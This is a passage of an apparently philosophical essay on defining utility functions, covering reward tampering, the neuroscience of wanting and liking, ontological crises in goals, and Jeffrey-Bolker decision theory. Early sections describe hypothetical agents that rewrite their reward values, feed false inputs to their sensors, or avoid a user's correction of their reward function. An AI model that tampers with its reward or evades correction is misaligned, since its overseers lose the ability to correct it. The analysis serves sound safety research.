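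Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives a higher reward for rocks until the agent visits the user's square, where the user corrects it. On two other squares, the agent can switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area.

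Everitt and colleagues represent such cases with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something for its effect on reward only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's actions to its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one such path runs through the future reward function. An old proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber removes the path by having the agent evaluate all future states with the reward function it has now. Where R(s, f) is the reward that function f assigns to state s, the agent's objective changes from

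Σ R(future state, future function)

to

Σ R(future state, present function)

An agent of this kind would refuse Mara's pill, because by her present standards the pill does nothing for her brother. It might refuse legitimate correction for the same reason. If it foresees that correcting its reward function would change how it acts later, it avoids the user and continues to gather rocks. If it plans as though its present function would govern all its later choices, it has no reason to avoid the user or alter the rewards, and it ends up gathering diamonds after the user corrects it. A third design treats the intended function as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it, so the agent must pursue a reward it never observes.

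None of this prevents tampering with inputs. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only nearby squares and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The reward function is still the one the designers intended, but it receives false information. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing rewards on the agent's whole history or, following Hibbard, on its beliefs about the hidden state.

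Belief-based rewards work only if the reward function decodes the beliefs correctly. One model might store 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might store the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the environment had not changed.

These remedies stop an agent from wireheading by defining its utility over something other than the reward signal. They keep the reward function, but the agent uses it to evaluate states, or beliefs about states, and no longer aims at the number it will receive.

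### Signals in the brain

Everitt and colleagues give a human example of each kind of tampering. Pleasure-producing drugs increase reward directly, and virtual reality provides false inputs. The comparison assumes that people have something like a reward signal, and the evidence for one begins with an accidental discovery by the psychologist James Olds.

According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds was giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), and rats would also press a lever for the current. The effect depends on where the electrode is. In an early test of 76 points in the brain, rats stimulated themselves at 36 and avoided stimulation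 at 11. Some rats pressed so persistently that they neglected food and sleep, and Everitt and colleagues mention similar effects in people who had electrodes implanted as a treatment.

This behaviour isn't always frantic. *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* reports that 18 rats made more orderly choices when they worked for stimulation than when they worked for food. More orderly choices don't necessarily mean that the rats had found direct access to what they had wanted all along.

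For many years, most neuroscientists would have called that thing pleasure and assumed that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments by Kent Berridge and colleagues that undermined this view. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so an experimenter can measure how much they like a taste without making them work for it. Berridge and colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in two reward-related regions of rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as before. They could also learn to dislike a taste, and a drug that doesn't act through dopamine could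 still make them like one more.

Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no sign of liking it more. Robinson and Berridge therefore distinguish "wanting", a motivational pull that depends on dopamine, from "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward. In people too, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce wanting but not liking, and Parkinson's patients, whose dopamine is depleted, rate milkshakes normally. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* attributes liking to a network of small, fragile "hotspots", separate from the large dopamine system.

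A utility function over "the reward signal" would have to specify which signal, "wanting" or "liking". *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* compares these to what economists call decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a choice, and experienced utility, how good it feels. A utility function over liking alone would leave out what moved the rats to act, since those without dopamine enjoyed sugar but made no effort to get it. "Wanting" fits behaviour better, but it often conflicts with what people say they want. Some people with addictions have intense urges to take a drug that they sincerely wish to give up and no longer expect to enjoy.

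*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge and Robinson write wanting without quotation marks when they mean an ordinary desire that something be the case, such as Mara's desire that her brother be well. Cues can trigger the dopamine kind of "wanting" without any such thought.

Not everyone accepts the separation. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Edmund Rolls's theory that a single specification of a goal explains both why an animal works for a reward and what it feels when it gets the reward. Rolls considers this more economical because genes then specify each goal only once. Others doubt that dopamine explains addiction to opioids, though Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that their theory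 can explain it. Neither dispute supports the idea that people want a signal. In Rolls's theory, too, the animal works to obtain a goal object.

### Reward as a cause of desires

When Berridge's group stimulated the dopamine system, the rats went after food. This suggests that a reward signal can shape what an animal wants without itself being what the animal wants. In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that something similar is true of trained AI systems. Rewards during training strengthen whatever computations led to them, and the resulting agent need not be trying to get reward. Abel and colleagues mention a related distinction between rewards that define a task and rewards that are only "bread crumbs" to help an agent learn it.

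Suppose a simple learning program takes over Mara's correspondence and receives a reward of 1 for each cheerful letter and 0 for each gloomy one. It keeps a score for each act and picks the act with the highest score. After long experience, its score for helping is 0.9. It has never tried forging, so the score for forging is still 0, and the program continues to help even though forging would earn more. Now suppose it occasionally experiments, and each forgery moves the score for forging halfway towards 1. The score rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.9375, so after four forgeries forging has the higher score and the program picks it.

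An AIXI-like planner wouldn't need the four trials, because it predicts the reward from each act and would start forging as soon as it understood the option. Turner's point holds for the first program but not for the planner, and Ring and Orseau's results are about planners. Everitt and colleagues likewise define a reinforcement-learning agent as one that optimises its reward signal. Their analysis shows what such an agent would have reason to do, not whether training produces one.

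A trained agent also might not pursue the task its designers had in mind. As long as the letters are honest, an agent that aims for cheerful letters earns the same rewards as one that aims for the brother's health, so training could produce either.

One way to test whether an agent wants a signal is to offer it a new way to get that signal. If it does, it should accept as soon as it understands the offer. Olds's experiment doesn't test this, because the rat had already felt the current in the place it returned to. People can consider such an offer in advance, and many would refuse the experience machine, although it promises better experiences rather than a particular brain state.

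Robinson and Berridge describe a study of cocaine users that gives more direct evidence. The users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too low for them to feel. They said that both buttons delivered placebo and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users did much the same for a low dose of morphine. An effect of the drug on the brain guided these choices, but the users can hardly have thought they were choosing that effect.

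A utility function that represents only behaviour would still rank the cocaine button higher. If it is meant to represent what the users want in the ordinary sense, that ranking is wrong, because they considered both buttons worthless. People do sometimes want an effect on their own brains, as when someone takes a drug for how it feels. Their utility functions should include that effect as one of the many things they want. Mara may have come to care about her brother because his company was rewarding when they were children. That would explain her concern for him but give her no reason to forge his letters.

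## Utility over physical states of the world

Mara's difficulty with letters goes away if her utility function takes the world itself as its input, including what happens in the distant country when nobody writes. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski gives this idea a strict form, which he calls reductive utility. It has three tenets:

1. A world is a possible physical configuration of the universe.
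2. A function that assigns a number to each world represents a rational agent's preferences.
3. That function is computable.

Demski describes this view in order to reject it. He admits it may be a straw man, since he has seen it defended only in conversation, but he thinks many people assume much of it.

The first tenet means that there is some basic stuff, such as quarks or fields, and a list of independent facts about it settles everything else. The second means that utility can depend on things nobody observes but not on anything outside the world, so no moral fact beyond the physical facts could change it. The third means that a program could read a description of a world and compute its utility to any desired accuracy. This excludes some simple-looking goals, such as somebody eventually pushing a button, because no finite part of the description can show that nobody ever will.

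### What reductive utility gets right

Let U(w) be 1 if Mara's brother is well in world w and 0 otherwise. Helping then ranks above forging, as it should. Unlike the ranking based on scores for histories, this one holds even if she could convince herself to trust the forged letters. If she considers forging the letters and then forgetting that she did, she evaluates the plan with her current probabilities, which give a 40 percent chance that he is ill. Her later confidence that he is well would be part of the resulting worlds, but it wouldn't change their utility.

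Reductive utility also accounts for the life insurance that Mara buys for her brother, because a world where the insurer pays after her death can have a higher utility than one where it defaults. She can care about the letters too, since they are ink on paper and therefore part of a world state. If her relief at reading them is a physical process in her brain, a world state also includes that relief.

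### A detector for brothers

"U(w) is 1 if he is well" hides most of the work. A physical configuration is a list of particles or field values, with no entry for brothers. The function therefore needs two stages:

U(w) = f(D(w))

Here D is a detector that takes the configuration, a description of particles, as input and outputs whether he is well. It has to identify one man in the universe, track him as food and breath replace his atoms, and classify which arrangements of his body count as healthy. A detector for friendship would be harder still, because whether two people are friends depends on their past, what they would do for each other and what each believes about the other, and the detector would have to derive all of this from the same description.

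Neither Mara nor anyone else could write such a detector, but this objection is weaker than it looks, because a utility function can represent her preferences without being written down in her head. Equations of motion likewise describe cyclists who have never seen them. If physical facts settle whether he is well, some function from physical configurations to the right answer exists, however long it would be.

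It is harder to say which physics the configurations belong to, since people cared about their brothers before anyone had a theory of matter. In a review of Demski's essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy takes the domain of reductive utility to be the universes possible according to the best available physics. Kosoy agrees with Demski that this creates a real problem, because the agent must change the domain whenever its physics improves. If the domain is instead given by the true physics, whatever that turns out to be, then nobody has ever known the inputs to their own utility function, and it is unclear what fixed the values for those inputs.

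### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's remedy for an ontological crisis is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. Let U₀ be the utility function on the old model, and let φ be a rule that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states. The translated function is

U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state, given new state) × U₀(old state)

The difficulty is finding φ. De Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state with some probability, and that state produces an observation. Tables of transition probabilities T, one for each action, and a table of observation probabilities A describe the whole model.

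He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling their states changes nothing. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to such a match. He therefore looks for φ together with a second rule, φ⁻¹, that translates from old to new. The pair is good if each model can be used to simulate the other. For example, to predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back.

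De Blanc measures the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when Q matches P and grows when Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely. The best pair minimises

Σ over actions [D(T₁‖φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(T₀‖φT₁φ⁻¹)] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

where the divergence of two tables is the sum over their starting states. The last two terms follow de Blanc's explanation in words, since his displayed formula has an extra matrix in each that makes the dimensions disagree.

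His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it stays put if it walks into an end, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search from random starting points found this translation, the best of ten runs:

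| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would expect.

The translation is still imperfect. In the new model, a step to the right from the middle square, square 3, always leads to square 4. In translation, the agent starts about evenly divided between old squares 2 and 3, and the step takes it to old squares 3 and 4. The rule for translating back sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and to new square 3 with probability 0.283, and it sends old square 4 to new square 5. The predicted result is therefore new square 4 with probability 0.36,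 square 5 with probability 0.50, and square 3 with probability 0.14. No pair of rules can remove all such errors, because a model with four squares cannot simulate one with five.

### Where the translation breaks

These errors are harmless for the right-end goal. But if the agent had wanted to stand on old square 3, its new utilities would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and it isn't clear what 0.496 means. It could be the probability that the middle square is the one the agent wanted, but there is no further fact for that probability to be about. Or it could mean that the middle square is about half as good as the fourth, which the old goal never implied.

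De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not feasible for large models. He also leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors or limbs. On the discussion page *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it was premature to look for an algorithm when so many hard philosophical questions were involved. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. The asymmetry matters less because the criterion includes each comparison in both directions, so swapping the two models leaves the total unchanged. But de Blanc gives no argument that this is the right measure of error for carrying values from one model to the other.

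The example of Mara's humours shows both the method's promise and a deeper fault. Suppose her old model had two states, humours balanced and humours unbalanced, and her new model, from modern medicine, has the states free of disease and diseased. If help and letters work the same way in both models, the method pairs balance with freedom from disease. Helping then scores 0.9 again, whereas it scored 0 when "balanced humours" was read literally.

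Now suppose medicine distinguishes her brother's disease from his mood, and that his letters follow his mood. The criterion scores a translation by how well it predicts letters and transitions, so it may well pair "balanced" with "in good spirits", even if Mara was worried about the disease. Nothing in the criterion represents what she cared about. It also can't show that an old state corresponds to nothing, since every new state must receive some mixture of old ones, so even a goal about ghosts would get a translation.

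### Diamonds

The corridor agent changes its model because de Blanc stipulates that it does. One objection to his whole set-up is that an agent with a fixed prior would never make such a change. If its prior and its utility function share one ontology, every hypothesis it can entertain is in that ontology, and no observation can raise the probability of a hypothesis it doesn't have. Its utility function therefore applies to everything it believes possible, and it never faces an ontological crisis.

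This is correct, but such an agent may still fail to do what its designers meant. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), an entry in the online reference work Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates why with the problem of specifying a program that would, given unlimited computing power, make about as much diamond as is physically possible. He chose diamond because it has a crisp definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. If the problem is hard even for diamond, the complexity of human values can't be the only source of difficulty.

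Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* tries to solve this with a version of AIXI. Ordinary AIXI doesn't work because its hypotheses are programs that output sensor readings, and there is no general way to identify and count the diamonds represented in an arbitrary program. Hibbard's agent had the same trouble finding John Smith. The designers therefore restrict the hypotheses to universes of classical atoms, as a physicist might have described them in 1900, and write a function that counts the bonds that make up diamond.

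The real universe follows quantum physics, but the agent must explain the results of quantum experiments with classical atoms. The simplest explanation available to it is a universe containing an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent then acts to increase the amount of diamond outside that computer. It is not obvious what it would do, but there is no reason to expect many diamonds.

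Arbital adds that giving no probability to universes made of quarks leads to the same behaviour as giving them all the same utility, because either way the agent's choices depend only on the remaining hypotheses. Mara would be in this position if she insisted on literal humours. Suppose she gives the humoral theory one chance in a million. If it were true, bleeding would make her brother well (utility 1) with probability 0.95, and antibiotics would have expected utility 0.6. All other worlds have utility 0, because nobody in them has humours. Overall, bleeding then has expected utility 0.00000095 and antibiotics 0.0000006, so she would have him bled even though she is almost certain that it would only weaken him.

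An agent can avoid ontological crises by never changing its theory of physics, but it then cares about a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. People adopt new theories of matter and still want much the same things, which suggests that their utility functions were never tied to one theory of physics.

A critic in the comments on Arbital's entry thinks the whole problem comes from the choice of example. According to the critic, diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into a world model by hand, which everybody already agreed would fail for anything important. An AI system would instead learn what a word refers to from its perceptions, and could use the same mechanism again after its model of physics changed. The critic still accepts that there is some real problem in getting an agent to care about things outside itself. The proposal seems right as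 engineering advice, but it doesn't support reductive utility, because the system learns the concept first and then uses it to determine the physical definition.

### Rescuing a utility function

Most people would say that an agent who wanted diamonds and then learned nuclear physics should conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this rebinding and says nobody has a formula for it. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends it as a rule for people. If something they value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default value that in the same way.

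The entry describes hypothetical people who care about warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. Scientists then prove that heat is disordered motion of particles. When these people picture particles bouncing around, they get no pleasant sense of warmth, and some conclude in despair that there is no such thing as heat. According to Arbital, they have confused the fact that heat is made of parts with a choice about values. They can accept that fact and still reject the claim that only fundamental heat could be worth having.

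Consistency alone doesn't settle whether a person who learns that warmth is particle motion should stop caring about warmth or care about the motion in the same way, since both responses are consistent. The argument is addressed to somebody who is still confused, and it appeals to her sense that it would be silly to end up valuing nothing because of a surprising discovery in physics. Arbital more or less admits that this is an appeal to intuition, but the intuition is strong, because hardly anybody stops valuing socks on learning that they are only threads.

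Rebinding to the nearest real thing can go wrong if a false theory has shaped the goal. Suppose the same people had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric was what made warmth good. The closest thing to caloric in modern physics might be electricity, which isn't what someone who wants a warm house is after. Arbital suggests going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory, and rescuing that. Mara should likewise go back to the concern for her brother that sent her to the old books, rather than look for the four substances in modern medicine that most resemble humours.

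It is less clear how far back a rescue should go. Arbital gives the example of Alice, who believes in private property and is troubled to learn that her body keeps exchanging atoms with the air. She could carry her belief over, since it did not come from a mistake about atoms, or start again from her feelings about ownership and desert. Arbital leaves open which of a person's explicit principles a rescue should preserve. Many are muddled or cruel, but some of the best, such as equal rights for everyone, may have come from factual mistakes.

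Some rescues also require new decisions about value. Once a diamond-lover knows about neutrons, she can ask whether carbon-14 counts, since it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even if everyone agreed on the facts about chimpanzees' brains, they would still have to decide which parts of a mind they had cared about. If "well" covered both freedom from disease and the ability to work, Mara has to make a similar decision, which physics doesn't settle.

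### Whether people have ontological crises

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that people don't already know how to do all this. In everyday thought, people divide the world into themselves, other people and mere matter, and treat each as basic. Pain, for example, seems attached to a person like a label. Dai compares this with a robot that collects spare change and whose model of the world contains only everyday objects. If someone replaced that model with particle physics, the robot would look for coins, find none in the list of particles, and crash.

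People avoid crashing because they never replace their everyday model of the world with physics. They consult physics for particular purposes, such as building a bridge. This has worked well so far, and it means they don't have to decide exactly which movements of particles are pain. Dai doubts that it would keep working if there were many copies of one person, or group minds with no clear boundaries. He also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation between the two models exists, which would make nihilism harder to dismiss.

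Hardly anyone stops wanting apples after learning about atoms, but this supports Dai's account of how people cope as much as it supports the idea that they have solved the problem. Some people do feel the crisis. Arbital suggests that someone who despairs because reality is "only atoms" is having trouble finding what she values in a model that doesn't mention it. Disputes about when a fetus begins to feel pain may have a similar source, although ignorance of the facts also plays a large part.

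Economists have studied a less drastic change, in which people become aware of possibilities they had never thought of. According to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a key axiom in the theories of Hayashi, of Karni and Vierø, and of Dominiak and Tserenjigmid is that a person's attitudes to risk stay the same as awareness grows. This is reasonable if Mara learns of a new disease her brother could catch, but it doesn't help when she learns that nobody has humours, because the old outcomes need reinterpreting.

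### Reading preferences off a physical world

De Blanc and Arbital start with a goal and look for what it corresponds to in physics. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) instead starts with a purely physical world and asks which utility functions the objects in it have. He aims to formalize preference utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences.

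His worlds are cellular automata. Each consists of cells that can take a finite number of values, and a fixed rule turns one state of all the cells into the next. An object, which Oesterheld calls a structure, is just a pattern of values on some finite group of cells. Nothing labels a pattern as an agent. Utility functions range over whole histories of the world, and the probability that a structure s existing at step i has the utility function u comes from Bayes' theorem:

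P(u, given s at i) = P(s at i, given u) × P(u) / P(s at i)

The prior P(u) is higher for utility functions with short descriptions. P(s at i, given u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose for s to exist at step i.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible structures on some group of cells, and consider three utility functions. The first is indifferent between all structures, so each has a probability of 0.001. Its prior is about 0.9. The second favours keeping one region of the grid filled, and has a prior of about 0.1. Ten structures, including s, do this equally well, so s has a probability of 0.1. The third favours histories in which exactly s exists, so s has a probability of 1, but the function takes so long to describe that its prior is one in a million. Multiplying each prior by the probability of s gives 0.0009, 0.01 and 0.000001, so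 the second function has a posterior probability of about 92 percent. A goal gains support if s serves it well and few other structures do, unless it is so specific to s that its long description gives it a very low prior.

Oesterheld then defines the structure's welfare in a history h as the average of u(h) over all utility functions u, weighted by these probabilities, and sums this welfare over all structures at all times. He doesn't have to say which objects are agents, because rocks should come out as almost certainly indifferent.

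The method answers one complaint against reductive utility. Mara does not need to know any physics, because an observer ascribes the function over physical histories to her. But the method needs a definition of rational choice, on which decision theorists disagree, and Oesterheld does not specify the choice probabilities. The sums and the simplicity prior cannot be computed, even for a toy world. The method also takes an object's goal to be the goal of someone who would have chosen that object. A person who wanted to stay dry would choose an umbrella, so the formula may ascribe to the umbrella a desire that its owner stay dry.

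Much depends on the prior, because behaviour alone can't show that something is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some goal in some environment, since one can always invent a situation in which the slightest departure from it ruins every chance of success. MacDermott (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, narrows the question by starting with a causal model and a given utility function, then measuring how well one can predict a variable by assuming that it optimises that function. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Oesterheld partly agrees, since he denies that there is any actual utility function behind the probabilities.

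In Mara's case, the inference depends heavily on the language the observer uses to measure simplicity. Suppose that, described in terms of cells or particles, a detector for her brother's health takes 1,000 more bits than a detector for cheerful letters. The prior then favours the letters by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Her brain would make her refuse a forger, which is evidence that her utility depends on her brother's health, but nobody can calculate whether that evidence is strong enough to outweigh the prior. In a language that already had short words for brothers and health, the difference could disappear. Changing the language alters the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, so theorists often treat the choice as minor, but here that amount may be as large as the detector's whole description.

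## Preferences over propositions instead of whole worlds

Mara's utility function needs a detector for brothers only if its inputs are physical configurations. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a decision theory whose inputs are propositions, such as the proposition that her brother is well. Mara gives each proposition a probability, which measures how strongly she believes it, and a desirability, which measures how much she would welcome learning that it is true. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the textbook that contains the chapter *Utility*, argues that a desire for a thing is a desire for some proposition to be true. For example, someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and would not be satisfied by owning a cup of tea locked in a safe.

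### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

In Savage's theory, beliefs are about states and desires are about consequences. His theorem requires a person to rank every possible act, meaning every function from states to consequences, including absurd ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who likes lemonade better on hot days. She has to include the weather in the consequence, or the value of lemonade will vary with the state. But then she must rank an act that gives her lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

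Savage's states also have to be independent of what Mara does, but whether her brother is well depends partly on whether she helps him. She could use three other states: he will be well with or without help (probability 0.6), only with help (0.3), or in neither case (0.1). Helping then has its usual expected utility of 0.9. But to list these states, she must already know which facts don't depend on her acts, whereas Savage wanted to derive a person's beliefs from her preferences.

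In Jeffrey's theory, acts are propositions too. Mara needs only the probability that her brother is well given that she helps, which is how she was already thinking about the choice.

### The averaging rule

If A and B cannot both be true, Jeffrey's rule for the proposition that one of them is true is

Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose Mara's brother has moved house. She thinks there is a 0.2 probability that he has gone to the coast, which would have desirability 10, and a 0.3 probability that he has gone to the capital, which would have desirability 0. The news that he has gone to one or the other then has desirability (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 4. Without the division, the result would be 2, and any sufficiently unlikely proposition would have a desirability near 0, however good or bad it was. If Mara came to think the two places equally likely,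 the desirability would rise to 5, even though she felt the same about each place.

The rule also gives a value to her letters. Suppose "he is well" has desirability 1 and "he is ill" 0, and she thinks she is equally likely to hire the forger or do nothing. A cheerful letter then has probability 0.8, and the probability that it arrives and he is well is 0.6, so its desirability is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Its desirability would rise to 1 if she learned that the letter was honest and fall to 0.6 if she learned that it was forged. A woman who wanted only cheerful letters would give it 1 in every case. Both women assign numbers to the same propositions, but the first gives "he is ill and the letter is cheerful" 0 and the second gives it 1.

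### Doing without complete worlds

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences such numbers can represent, a question Jeffrey's rule leaves open. He presented the result to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967). *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) gives a clear account for economists.

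Bolker starts with a collection of propositions. If it contains A and B, it also contains "not A" and "A or B". He then removes the impossible proposition, so nobody has to rank it. The collection is also atomless, meaning one can always divide a proposition into more specific ones. Broome's example is "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The swimmer may or may not get cramp, and if she does, she may or may not drown. One can always divide a proposition further by specifying how some coin would land. The division never ends, so no proposition in the collection describes a single complete world.

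A person's preferences over these propositions must be complete, transitive and, in a certain sense, continuous. They must also satisfy two further axioms:

- **Averaging:** if A and B cannot both be true and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
- **Impartiality:** a certain test of whether two propositions are equally probable always gives the same answer.

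To see how the test works, suppose Mara's brother might instead have gone to the mountains, with probability 0.2, and that she is indifferent between the mountains and the capital. "Coast or mountains" then has desirability 5, compared with 4 for "coast or capital". She prefers the first, which shows that she thinks he is less likely to have gone to the mountains than to the capital. Impartiality requires the same result whichever third place she uses instead of the coast, as long as she isn't indifferent between it and the other two.

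Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". In notes for a 1998 symposium, also called *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker compared the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles. This is a little awkward for Jeffrey, who thought the main virtue of his theory was that it didn't use gambles.

If preferences satisfy all the axioms, there are a probability P and a second additive quantity v such that the ratio v(A)/P(A), called the desirability of A, ranks every proposition correctly. However, the preferences may not determine P. Suppose Mara cares only about whether her brother is well, which she gives probability 0.6. If a proposition that is certain to be true has desirability 0, because it is no news, "well" could have desirability 2 and "ill" −3. The same preferences would fit a woman who gave "well" a probability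 of only 0.3, with desirabilities of 4 and about −1.7, provided her other probabilities changed to match. The decision theorist James Joyce thinks this is as it should be, because we shouldn't expect to learn exactly what someone believes from her preferences alone. To make P unique, one can add axioms about which propositions the person finds more likely.

Ranking acts by the news they bring has another well-known drawback. Broome discusses twins who must each act nicely or nastily. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets 0. They think alike, so suppose each is 90 percent sure the other will do what she does. On Jeffrey's theory, being nice then has desirability 4.5 and being nasty 1.6. But neither can influence the other, and each gains by being nasty whatever the other does, so most people think the theory is wrong about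 how the twins should act. Broome replies that the theory can still be right about value, since a twin would have good reason to be pleased by the news that she was going to be nice. This dispute is about how to choose between acts, and someone can have preferences over propositions and still choose acts by what they cause.

### Chairs, quarks and a button

Demski uses this framework to argue against reductive utility, the view that utility is a computable function of physical configurations. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* starts from the agent instead of the universe. The agent infers both chairs and quarks from what she senses, so propositions about either can have desirabilities directly. Mara can give "he is well" a desirability without a function that identifies her brother in a configuration of particles. Facts about particles affect her preferences only through her beliefs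 about what those facts mean for him.

A defender of reductive utility would say that the value of "he is well" must be an average over the worlds where he is well. Demski replies that Mara never has to evaluate a world; her desirabilities only have to be consistent when she divides a proposition into cases. He finds it hard to believe that people have even approximate utility functions, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

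He also argues that this allows goals that reductive utility excludes. In one version of the procrastination paradox, an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day it likes, and −10 if it never does. It can always wait another day and still get 10, but if it waits forever, it gets −10. No program can compute this utility from a description of the world.

The agent's expectations can still be easy to compute. Suppose it gives probability 0.4 to pressing on the first day, 0.2 to the second, and half as much to each later day as to the day before, which leaves 0.2 for never pressing. Its expected utility is 6 at the start, 3.3 after one day without a press, 0 after two and −3.3 after three. Pressing now guarantees 10, so the agent presses at once.

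Demski doesn't present this as a solution to the paradox. He prefers to combine the framework with logical induction, a method that lets an agent revise its expectations freely as long as nobody can easily exploit them with bets. If waiting had some real benefit, such an agent might wait forever while always expecting to stop, and its expectations would be coherent but wrong.

### Kosoy's objections

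Kosoy thinks Jeffrey's framework offers only a hint of how to define preferences in terms of high-level concepts. It doesn't specify the language in which an agent builds its propositions or how observations change their desirability. And no one has proved results about it that would make it a useful guide to action.

The objection about updating can be partly answered. If Mara becomes certain of E, and what she ultimately cares about stays the same, the new desirability of A can be the old desirability of "A and E". *The kinematics of belief and desire* goes further, using Jeffrey's account of learning from uncertain evidence to model changes in preference. The objection about language is harder to answer. Bolker assumes a collection of propositions that is already complete, and his axioms don't explain how Mara came to have the concept of a brother or what she should do when she acquires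 a new concept.

Kosoy's other objection is that the expected utility can be uncomputable. Suppose coin flips select a random computer program at the beginning of time, and someone presses the button on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. For any given day, an agent can calculate the probability of a press by running the short programs that could have halted by then. But the probability that anyone ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. No program can compute this number, called Chaitin's constant or Ω, to arbitrary accuracy. With Demski's payoffs, the expected utility is 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too. The agent can keep raising its lower bound on Ω as more programs halt, but it has no general way to tell how far the bound is from Ω.

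Demski's example therefore works because he chose convenient probabilities. Logical induction would still give the agent an estimate in Kosoy's case, but wouldn't guarantee that its estimates converge to the truth. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions before theorists properly understand computable ones. She points to her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, as a way to solve the ontology problem while keeping a utility function.

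None of this counts against using propositions as the domain of utility. Demski later conceded that he had combined three separate points: that beliefs can attach to propositions without worlds, that utilities can too, and that an uncomputable utility function is less strange as a result. Kosoy's random program is a problem only for the third point, so someone could accept the first two and still insist that every desirability be computable.

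### Subjective naturalism

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) defend Jeffrey's framework on different grounds in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. They treat an agent as one physical system among others and argue that a model of her should meet two conditions. Richness requires the model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about herself. Austerity requires it to leave out anything she thinks is impossible.

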